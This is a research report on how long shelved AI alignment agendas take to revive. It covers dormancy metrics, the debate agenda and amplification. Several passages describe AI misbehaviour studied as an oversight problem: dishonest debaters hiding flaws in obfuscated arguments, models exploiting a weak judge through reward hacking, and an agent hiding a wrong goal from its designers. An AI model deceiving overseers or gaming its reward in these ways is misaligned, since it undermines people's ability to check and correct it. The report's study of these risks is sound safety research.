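# How long dormant AI alignment agendas take to revive, and what that means under short timelines

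## What counts as a dormant agenda, and how its dates are measured

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems so capable that people cannot check their work step by step. Researchers group this work into agendas, which are programmes of research with a shared aim and method, spanning several papers and often several groups. One agenda has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and another tries to design an agent that does not resist shutdown. Agendas stall for fairly mundane reasons. Many proposals from the 2010s concerned machines that did not exist yet, and researchers have little to publish on an untestable idea after the first few papers. The groups are also tiny. Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) lists five or fewer full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of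 the theoretical agendas, where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-time people adding up to one. At that size, a single departure or lapsed grant can stop an agenda even if nobody has refuted it.

Several agendas that researchers set out between about 2012 and 2018 lost most of their people, then drew new work once capable language models existed. People who hold short timelines think that AI able to do most AI research, or to escape human control, is likely within a few years. If a shelved agenda takes six years to revive, it may come back too late to help them. To decide whether to keep an agenda recoverable, they need to estimate its insurance value, which is the expected benefit of being able to revive it if the favoured approaches fail, minus the cost of keeping it recoverable. That estimate depends on how long revival takes, which has to be measured from dates that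 two people reading the same record would agree on.

### Dates and intervals

An agenda's proposal date is the date of the first public document that sets it out as work to be done. A passing remark in an older essay does not count, and neither does an internal memo that became public later.

An agenda is dormant when at least two of three indicators (publications, a staffed group and dedicated funding) stay near zero or far below their earlier peak for two years or more. Revival is the first new work after dormancy. To exclude isolated papers, that work counts only if further work, a staffed group or funding follows within two years. An agenda that has not revived by the date of measurement is a censored case, which gives only a lower bound on its lag.

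This report measures four intervals between these dates and a few others. One of these other dates is that of the capability milestone, a model release or test result that marks a new level of AI ability.

| Interval | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Total lag | proposal date | revival |
| Dormant interval | last substantial work before dormancy | revival |
| Response time | the capability milestone that made the agenda testable | revival |
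| Restart time | the decision to resume the agenda | a result that others can use |

Suppose an agenda first appears in a paper in March 2014 and its last substantial paper comes out in March 2017 (these dates are invented). A language model good enough to test it arrives in March 2022. A laboratory decides to take it up in September 2022, publishes in March 2023, and in September 2024 releases a method that others can use. The total lag is nine years, the dormant interval is six years, the response time is one year, and the restart time is two years. All four numbers are correct, so someone arguing about shelved agendas could pick whichever supported their case. The total lag mostly measures how early the idea came. The restart time would matter most to someone with short timelines, but it is also the hardest to measure, because laboratories seldom publish the date on which they decided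 to take up an agenda.

Both two-year windows leave some recent cases unsettled. As of December 2026, an agenda whose last paper appeared in 2025 cannot yet count as dormant. A paper from autumn 2026 that ends a long gap counts as a provisional revival until further work follows it.

### Publications

The obvious way to spot dormancy is to count papers, but in a fast-growing field an agenda's share of papers can fall sharply while its output stays steady. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the 69,290 main-track papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Over the same period, agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, even though its output rose slightly, from about six papers to about eight.

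Shares have also given odd results in *Paper Espresso* (2026), a study of how AI research topics mature. The study divides a topic's average share of papers over the latest three months by its highest share ever, and puts topics well below their peak with no sign of recovery in a "trough". Large language models are in the trough even though the number of papers about them is still growing, so a low share doesn't show that a topic is dormant. The publication indicator should therefore use the number of papers, with the share beside it as a warning that an agenda may be standing still while the field grows. Deciding whether a count is "far below the peak" still takes judgement. If an agenda drops from six papers a year to two, it has lost two-thirds of its output, but the difference of four papers might only reflect one doctoral student finishing.

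Conference counts also miss a lot of work. Silva found two papers in six years whose main topic was AI control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its overseers. Gavin guessed that about ten people were working on control in 2023 alone. The gap arises partly because each paper was assigned a single main topic and workshop papers were excluded, and partly because alignment researchers often publish outside conferences. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers and found growth from 2016 on, but it left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites it describes as central for parts of the field. An agenda can begin and end on those sites without ever appearing at a conference. This report therefore counts dated forum posts that contain research as publications, equal to papers.

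### People and money

The Shallow Review, an annual index of technical AI safety work, is the best public record of staffing. Its three editions are the 2023 list by Gavin, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Each entry covers one agenda and typically lists some names, the funders, the year's outputs and a guess at the number of FTEs. The compilers acknowledge that the review is rough; they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. The latest edition stops at 30 November 2025, so information about 2026 has to come from papers and announcements.

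| Edition | Links | FTE estimates | Funding | Main division of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 200 | single guesses, many blank | rough sums, often for a whole organisation | understanding models, controlling them, having AI solve the problem, theory |
| 2024 | about 300 | mostly bands, such as 1–10 | publicly announced sums, many missing | chiefly understanding versus control |
| 2025 | about 800 | mostly bands | funders without sums | chiefly methods that look only at behaviour versus methods that look inside the model |

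The three editions mostly cannot be read as a time series. Links nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but on the *Methodology* page of the review's website, the compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360. They say they searched harder for the 2025 edition, using software that gathered over 3,000 candidate links. An agenda with four listed outputs in 2024 and ten in 2025 may therefore not have grown. The compilers also warn that a missing paper or name is not strong evidence of absence.

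The FTE figures have the same problem. The largest category in every edition is the feedback-based tuning that most AI companies do after initial training. The guesses for it were about 1,000 people in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025, but the companies are unlikely to have halved that work. Bands also hide changes, since an agenda that grows from 11 people to 49 stays in "10–50". The estimates can only show roughly whether an agenda has nobody, a few people or many people working on it, but that is usually enough to judge whether it is dormant.

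Dating the end of a group is harder, because groups rarely announce it on the day it happens. For example, the research organisation Ought had worked on splitting hard questions into small ones that AI could answer. By the time the 2023 list came out, most of its former staff were at a new organisation, and Gavin could report only that some sort of pivot or spin-off had happened.

OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. The 2024 edition put the team's name in its Graveyard, a list of inactive agendas and groups. A reader objected in the comments that, according to press coverage, OpenAI had dissolved the team itself and not just the name, and recalled that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had complained of missing computing power even before that. One of the compilers replied that the agenda was still active elsewhere, with relevant work continuing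 under OpenAI's Alignment Science team. If both are right, resources shrank before the team closed and research continued afterward, so the closure date doesn't show when the decline began or when the research ended. The date of the last output is a better marker, though it tends to be late, since papers often appear months after their authors have moved on.

Money is the weakest indicator. Gavin entered the same $5.3 million, a whole year's resources for the organisation Redwood Research, under two separate agendas, and the entire $12.2 million of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under reward learning. Adding up the column would therefore count some of the money twice. Amounts for a single agenda are available mainly for very small projects, such as $33,200 for one researcher's work on AI predictors that have no incentive to manipulate the outcomes they predict. The 2024 edition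 tried to show funders how much others had already paid for each agenda, but admitted that this "proves to be hard". The edition a year later no longer collected amounts. Funders' own grant lists are of limited help, because a grant usually goes to an organisation, which then decides how to divide it among agendas.

No single indicator is reliable enough to classify an agenda as dormant. A group can close while its former members keep publishing, and a backlog of papers can come out after its funding ends. An agenda therefore counts as dormant only if two of the three indicators are down at the same time for two years.

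### What citations can date

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, already has a method for identifying "sleeping beauties", papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention. Earlier studies identified them using hand-set thresholds for how long a paper went unnoticed and how many citations it later received. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the thresholds with a single number, the beauty coefficient.

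Write $c_t$ for the citations that a paper receives $t$ years after publication, and $t_m$ for the year in which its yearly citations peak. Now draw a straight line from the count in year 0 to the count in the peak year:

$$\ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\, t$$

The beauty coefficient $B$ adds up how far the paper falls short of that line each year, relative to the citations it did receive:

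$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1, c_t\}}$$

A paper scores zero if its citations climb steadily along the line or, by definition, if they peak in its first year. Long neglect followed by a high peak gives a large value. Dividing by $c_t$ penalizes early citations, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero in years without citations. The awakening time is the year, up to the peak, when the citation curve is farthest from the line.

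For example, a paper with 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 citations in its first six years peaks in year 5, counting the first year as year 0. The line from its year 0 count to its peak rises by 8/5 = 1.6 citations a year.

| Year | Citations | Line | Shortfall | Shortfall ÷ max(1, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
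| 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 15.8. The shortfall is largest in year 4, so the awakening time is year 4, just before the jump to ten citations. With numbers this small, the coefficient is sensitive to single citations. One citation in year 4 instead of two would have raised it to 20.0. The coefficient also cannot identify a dormant paper before its citations surge. At the end of year 3, the same paper would have scored zero, because its peak up to then was the year of publication. The formula therefore cannot distinguish a dormant agenda that will revive from one that won't.

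Ke and colleagues computed the coefficient for more than 22 million papers from all the sciences. Many sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication. The coefficient varied continuously, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Dormancy probably has no natural threshold either, so the two-year minimum is a convention.

*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) restates a 2004 finding that the probability of awakening after a deep sleep falls rapidly, as a power law, with the length of the sleep. For lighter sleep, the length matters less. In van Raan's counts for physics, 989,205 papers went uncited for their first five years, and 52 of them, about 5 in 100,000, then drew at least five citations a year over the next two years. Of the 555,276 papers that went uncited for ten years, 3 did so, roughly a tenth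 of that rate. Among papers that averaged no more than one citation a year while asleep, including the uncited ones, the rate fell only from about 166 in 100,000 after five years to about 48 after ten.

Most papers that never deserved attention are still dormant after ten years. As other papers are revived and leave the pool, the average chance of revival among those left falls, even if no single paper's prospects have changed. These figures therefore don't show that waiting reduces a paper's chance of revival. They also don't show that occasional citations improve that chance, since better papers may be more likely to receive them.

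Citations alone can't date a revival, because a paper can be cited while nobody works on its agenda. Critics cite it, surveys list it, and authors mention it in their introductions as something people once tried. The growth of the field makes this worse. If a tenth of the safety papers in Silva's count had cited some old proposal out of courtesy, it would have received about 3 citations in 2020, 16 in 2023 and 128 in 2025, which would look like a revival even if nobody had worked on the proposal. Citations can also miss a real revival when people take up an old method under a new name and cite only each other. A burst of citations is a good hint about where to look for a revival, but the date still has to come from the new work.

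### Renamed work and disputed dates

Agendas are renamed often enough to distort the picture of which ones are dormant. Gavin wrote in 2023 that in five years the live agendas had "changed completely", with a footnote exempting categories as vague as "ontology identification". Read literally, that would leave nothing from 2018 alive, but the Graveyard at the end of the same list suggests that some of the turnover was relabelling. According to its entries, debate now goes by other names, including critiques. Iterated amplification, which builds a strong overseer out of many copies of a weaker one, continues in critiques and recursive reward modelling. Impact measures, which penalise an AI system for side effects, have become "power aversion". Oracle AI, the idea of a system that only answers questions, is "not dead", since nearly everything built on language models falls under it.

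Later work under another name counts as a revival if it pursues the same aim by recognisably the same method, follows a period of dormancy, and has a documented link to the older agenda, either because it cites the earlier work as a source or because some of its authors took part in that work. If there was no dormant period, the agenda merely changed its name. Work that shares the aim but drops the method counts only as later work on the same problem, and its date is not used to calculate the lags. The link requirement is the strictest and will exclude some real resemblances, such as a chatbot that happens to behave like an oracle. It is needed to judge whether keeping old agendas works as insurance. When people reinvent a method without having read the old papers, those papers did not help them, so the interval is not evidence of the value of having kept them.

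Disputes over dates will remain, as the exchange about Superalignment suggests. Where the record supports more than one date, this report gives the lag as a range. The shortest lag runs from the latest defensible starting date to the earliest defensible revival date, and the longest runs from the earliest start to the latest revival. If an agenda's proposal could date from 2016 or 2018, and its revival from 2022 or 2023, the lag is four to seven years. Giving the midpoint, five and a half years, would overstate the precision of the evidence. Two events dated only to 2017 and 2022 could be anywhere from just over four to just under six years apart, so the report includes months in a lag only when both documents are dated to the month.

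## Debate between AI systems

Training on human feedback works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) proposed getting past that limit by training two AI systems to argue against each other, so that each exposes the other's errors to a human who could not have found them alone. Several new debate experiments appeared in 2023 and 2024, after a quiet period that only arguably counts as dormancy.

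### The 2018 proposal

The game has five rules:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may agree.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss.

The models improve by playing against each other many times, as Go programs do. Users of the finished system need only the model's first answer, because training should have taught it to give one it can defend.

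Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters arguing over where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob answers that Bali is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can check that last point. The exchange stays short because the debaters follow a single line of argument, ignoring beaches, prices and everything else, and a debater who switches to another line loses.

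Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, suggests that such a game could be very powerful. Replace the human with a fast algorithm $H$. Alone, $H$ can settle only easy questions (the class P). If one model hands it a solution to check, it can settle the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find. With two opposed models making statements $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on, Alice can win the debate over a question $q$ exactly when

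$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until $H$ accepts. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.

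Suppose the question is how many primes there are below $2^{100}$, a number with 31 digits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 100 rounds they are down to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. However, the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, because Alice has to know the true count and Bob has to know which half contains the error.

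Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the first experiment used pictures. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two programs saw the whole digit, one committed to the true label and the other to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4%, when the pixels were chosen at random, to 88.9%. With four pixels, it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

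Part of this gain came from the set-up, since the judge in the debate chose between two labels instead of ten, although the liar won if any of the nine possible lies worked. When the liar did not have to commit to a label and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for lying, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters searched for good moves with full access to the judge and were not trained, so the experiment did not show whether training would find honest strategies.

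### Human debaters and obfuscated arguments

In the next tests, people played all the roles. Irving and colleagues had already built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and in informal games they found it extremely difficult to lie. *Debate update*, a post by Barnes and Christiano that later papers date to 2020, describes harder tests, many of them on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat in these tests, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them.

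One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and settle on the convenient meaning later. The researchers countered this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment it made the statement, so that the opponent could question a copy that did not know where the debate had gone since. This rule, called cross-examination, expanded the class of problems that debate can in theory solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. Another trick was to return to the same question forever, which the researchers countered by deducting part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

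The researchers who named the problem of obfuscated arguments had no remedy for it. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot say which step to attack.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite but never factored. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has no prime factors. One of the two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. If the honest debater objects that the argument must contain an error somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

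In this example, a judge might notice that one argument is much stranger than the other. That was harder with the physics questions. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of the honest arguments already had around 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

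The problem made the complexity results much less promising. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified in full. In the analogy, this lowers debate from NEXP to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness.

### Was debate dormant in 2021 and 2022?

Barnes and Christiano thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably make more progress on the problem than more human debates. They had also started considering other approaches, including ways to trust what a model generalises from its training data without verifying each case by debate. These views are better evidence of when the work changed direction than anyone's departure from OpenAI. Barnes was still a researcher there on 8 April 2021, when AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety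 research, released an interview with her about debate.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) returned to the theory in November 2023. Irving, who had commented on drafts of the 2020 post, was at Google DeepMind by then. The literature reviews in later debate papers list nothing by Irving on the subject from 2021 or 2022. Irving may well have stayed interested, but under the definition, interest that produces no papers, group or funding doesn't keep an agenda active.

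Those reviews also list no debate experiments from 2021, but a group based mainly at New York University published two in 2022. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with a story to pick the right answer. They did best when they saw the writers' chosen quotations without the arguments. The second, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. The judges were again slightly less accurate with the arguments than without them, though the difference was not statistically significant.

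The two 2022 papers count as work on the debate agenda even though their results were null. Both cite the 2018 proposal and test whether opposing arguments help a judge who lacks the debaters' knowledge. Two papers in a year is also no slower than OpenAI's project, which produced the original paper and a few follow-ups in three years. Each 2022 paper had seven authors, and the same laboratory was running pilots for its next debate experiment that autumn.

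Only dedicated funding seems to have stayed near zero throughout. The April paper's acknowledgments list Samsung, Apple, the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, but no grant for debate. Debate was not dormant, since dormancy requires two indicators to be down for two years. The work had moved from a company to a university and, for a while, produced discouraging results.

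### Better results in 2023 and 2024

The autumn pilots led to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which drew questions from the same collection of stories as the 2022 papers but changed the debate format. Judges saw only short quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal, and they could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters came from the university's debate team. For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

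Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The first good result for debate in natural language therefore came from better experimental design, before language models could reproduce it.

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) showed debate working with language models, again on stories that the judge could not read. In the best set-up, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This is the most direct support so far for the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, although it comes from one kind of task.

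Hiding the story makes the task easy for debate, however, because the debaters can help just by passing on information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, most of which gave the judge the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but they acknowledge that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably a weak baseline. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

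| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | With debate | Judge alone | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | hired writers | people | 72.2% | 74.8% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | mostly student debaters | people | 84% | not tested | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | language models | people | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | language models | language models | 76% | 48% | 54% |
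| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | language models | language models | varies by task | higher or lower, depending on task and judge | lower on every task |

The judges in the October 2022 experiment could search the story for five minutes, while Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had only the question and the two answers, so the two groups' accuracy rates (74.8% and 60%) are not comparable.

Theoretical work on debate resumed in the same month as Michael and colleagues' paper. In the 2018 version, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The human answers a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. However, the protocols require that the debaters be able to write out the complete argument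 in a form that people could check. This avoids obfuscation but gives up the main attraction of the original game, in which nobody had to write out the whole argument.

A search for the word "debate" would exaggerate this revival because it would also find papers on multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question, and often vote, to reach a more accurate answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this technique from debate before a judge, which is meant to help a weaker overseer supervise stronger systems. Papers that only try to raise accuracy do not count towards the revival. The 2024 review by Kenton and colleagues cites two debate experiments from 2023 that concern oversight, and three papers from the same year that use debate to improve translation, text assessment or mathematical and factual accuracy, so including both kinds would raise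 the count from two to five.

### Obfuscation, funding and training since 2025

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to the problem that Barnes and Christiano had left open. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability and no longer has to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If her argument hides a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can assign low probabilities, and Alice has no reliable way to show that any of them is wrong. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average with about as much computation as Alice uses.

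The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent steps are all true. It is about 90% likely to hold if each step is 99.9% certain, but only 37% likely if each is 99% certain, and Bob's estimates may not be precise enough to distinguish the two cases. Honest provers therefore need a "stable" argument, one that survives small changes in the probabilities. The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduced a protocol that no other can beat if human judgement is available only as a black box.

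Irving worked on prover-estimator debate at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Irving was the institute's chief scientist, according to a UK government press release announcing the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. By July 2026 Irving had moved to an organisation called Resolution.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. That averages about £450,000 per grant, and the project lists a maximum of £1 million. The fund covers alignment research in general, so these sums are only an upper limit on what debate received from it.

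Debate was originally proposed as a training method, but most experiments up to 2024 used debaters that had not been trained to debate. An exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported a small but significant gain in judge accuracy on reading questions. The larger test came in August 2026 with *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Normally, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), and its real accuracy falls while its reward keeps rising. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise its own solutions in a second role, and the judge read the criticism before deciding.

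Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap, but the more useful result was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, whereas without debate it declined. Most tasks that need oversight have no answer key, so nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. The result depended on a 150-word limit on each criticism. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct.

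Human judges have exploitable weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories in which one side used tricks such as needless jargon or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not the suspect was guilty. The study included only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tricks is probably smaller.

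In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 did better with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they began with mainstream views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar science and technology, without giving the debaters private information. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. This is a gain on a harder kind of test, but guessing would have scored 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

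Theorists have meanwhile taken up questions that the 2018 paper barely addressed. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how little of a transcript a judge needs to inspect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can reach the right verdict through true statements and still mislead the judge by revealing facts selectively. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents a competing approach that uses a single prover and no opponent. At least seven papers on debate as oversight appeared between February and October 2026, compared with two in all of 2022.

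### The dated record

Debate has had no dormant interval under the definition of dormancy, and therefore no revival. This classification depends on counting two papers that reported null results, using arguments that hired writers had prepared in advance, and these arguably barely continued the original programme. If those papers do not count, the gap runs from 2020 to November 2023, and the burst of work in the following year easily meets the test for a revival.

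| | Counting the 2022 papers | Setting them aside |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | May 2018 | May 2018 |
| Last work before the gap | *Debate update*, 2020 | *Debate update*, 2020 |
| Next work | April 2022 | November 2023 |
| Dormant interval | none, because the gap was too short | just under three to just under four years |
| Total lag | none; 3 years 11 months if April 2022 is treated as a revival anyway | 5 years 6 months |

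The total lag to compare with other agendas is therefore about four to five and a half years, though debate may not count as a revived agenda.

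## Amplification, task decomposition and approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, also proposed two related ideas for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. His December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* describes AI systems that take whatever action a person would rate highest, without aiming at any distant outcome. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and two colleagues tested at OpenAI in 2018, gives the supervisor copies of the AI system as assistants, then trains the system to match what the supervisor can do with their help.

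Work on amplification gradually turned into work on related methods, and it is debatable whether the agenda ever went dormant. Approval-directed training had a clearer revival in January 2025, when *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of it at Google DeepMind.

### Choosing actions by approval

The essay describes an AI system called Arthur, overseen by a human called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur relies on predictions, Hugh rarely has to rate anything and can oversee many Arthurs at once. The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them, so in chess it would pass over a brilliant move if Hugh couldn't see the point of it.

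Christiano thought this was worth accepting because such a system should fail gently. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from its designers. But if Hugh is tired and rates Arthur's actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and Hugh soon notices.

The ratings still have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggested penalising dangerous mistakes much more heavily than excessive caution. If Hugh would give −1,000 (an invented figure) for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating falls to about −9 and Arthur doesn't cross.

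Christiano's main worry was that an agent might need goals of its own to become good at predicting approval. He proposed that Hugh's approval should also govern Arthur's internal decisions, such as which calculation to run next, but left open whether anyone could build such a system.

Christiano also suggested that Arthur could compensate for the limits of Hugh's ability by advising him on the ratings or helping to oversee a more powerful successor. Amplification developed this suggestion into a training method.

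### How amplification works

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a human expert, $H$, who answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, giving each one to a copy of the model, $X$, and combining the answers. They call this assisted human $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. The model then learns to give the same answers directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

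One of their test problems uses a table that sends each number to another. For example, a small table might send 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1, and the task would be to find the number reached after following it five times from 1.

1. $H$ asks one copy of $X$ where two steps from 1 lead. The answer is 2.
2. $H$ asks another copy where two steps from 2 lead. The answer is 3.
3. $H$ looks up the last step, from 3 to 5, and answers 5.

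At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can manage only two or three steps by looking each one up. Once $X$ has learned to answer those questions, $H$ can combine its answers to cover four to seven steps. The next round reaches 15 steps, and two more reach 63, the longest chain in the experiment. (In practice the rounds overlap, because the model trains continuously.)

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five such puzzles, including finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

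However, the expert in these experiments was a hand-written program, so the results did not show that people can break down important problems. They did show that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without errors piling up, which was a worry because the training target keeps moving. Christiano and colleagues sketched how someone might compare two designs for a public transport system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, then splitting those questions further, but they left a convincing demonstration to future work.

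### From factored cognition to Elicit

The nonprofit research lab Ought studied whether people can split up realistic problems, an idea it called factored cognition. From about 2018, it ran experiments in which each participant worked briefly on one piece of a problem without seeing the whole.

Around the same time, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind described recursive reward modelling, a close relative of amplification, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A model learns from human feedback to score an agent's behaviour, and agents trained this way help people judge the next, harder task. Amplification was still a standard reference point in 2020, when many of the approaches in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* built on it.

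OpenAI tried task decomposition on long texts in September 2021. It trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries until only one was left. People could judge each summary without reading the whole book. This was much closer to a real task than the puzzles of 2018. However, a fixed procedure divided the text, so nobody had to think of useful subquestions.

By then Ought was turning to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, which its staff treated as a way to put their ideas about supervision into practice. Funders kept supporting Ought. By June 2022 it had received nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry that Leo and Pablo (2020) kept up to date. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) records a further grant of $358,000, published in July 2023.

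In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. Christiano was one of the three board members who approved the sale. They expected Ought's operations to be "minimal for the next few years", but said it might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors. Elicit had raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month.

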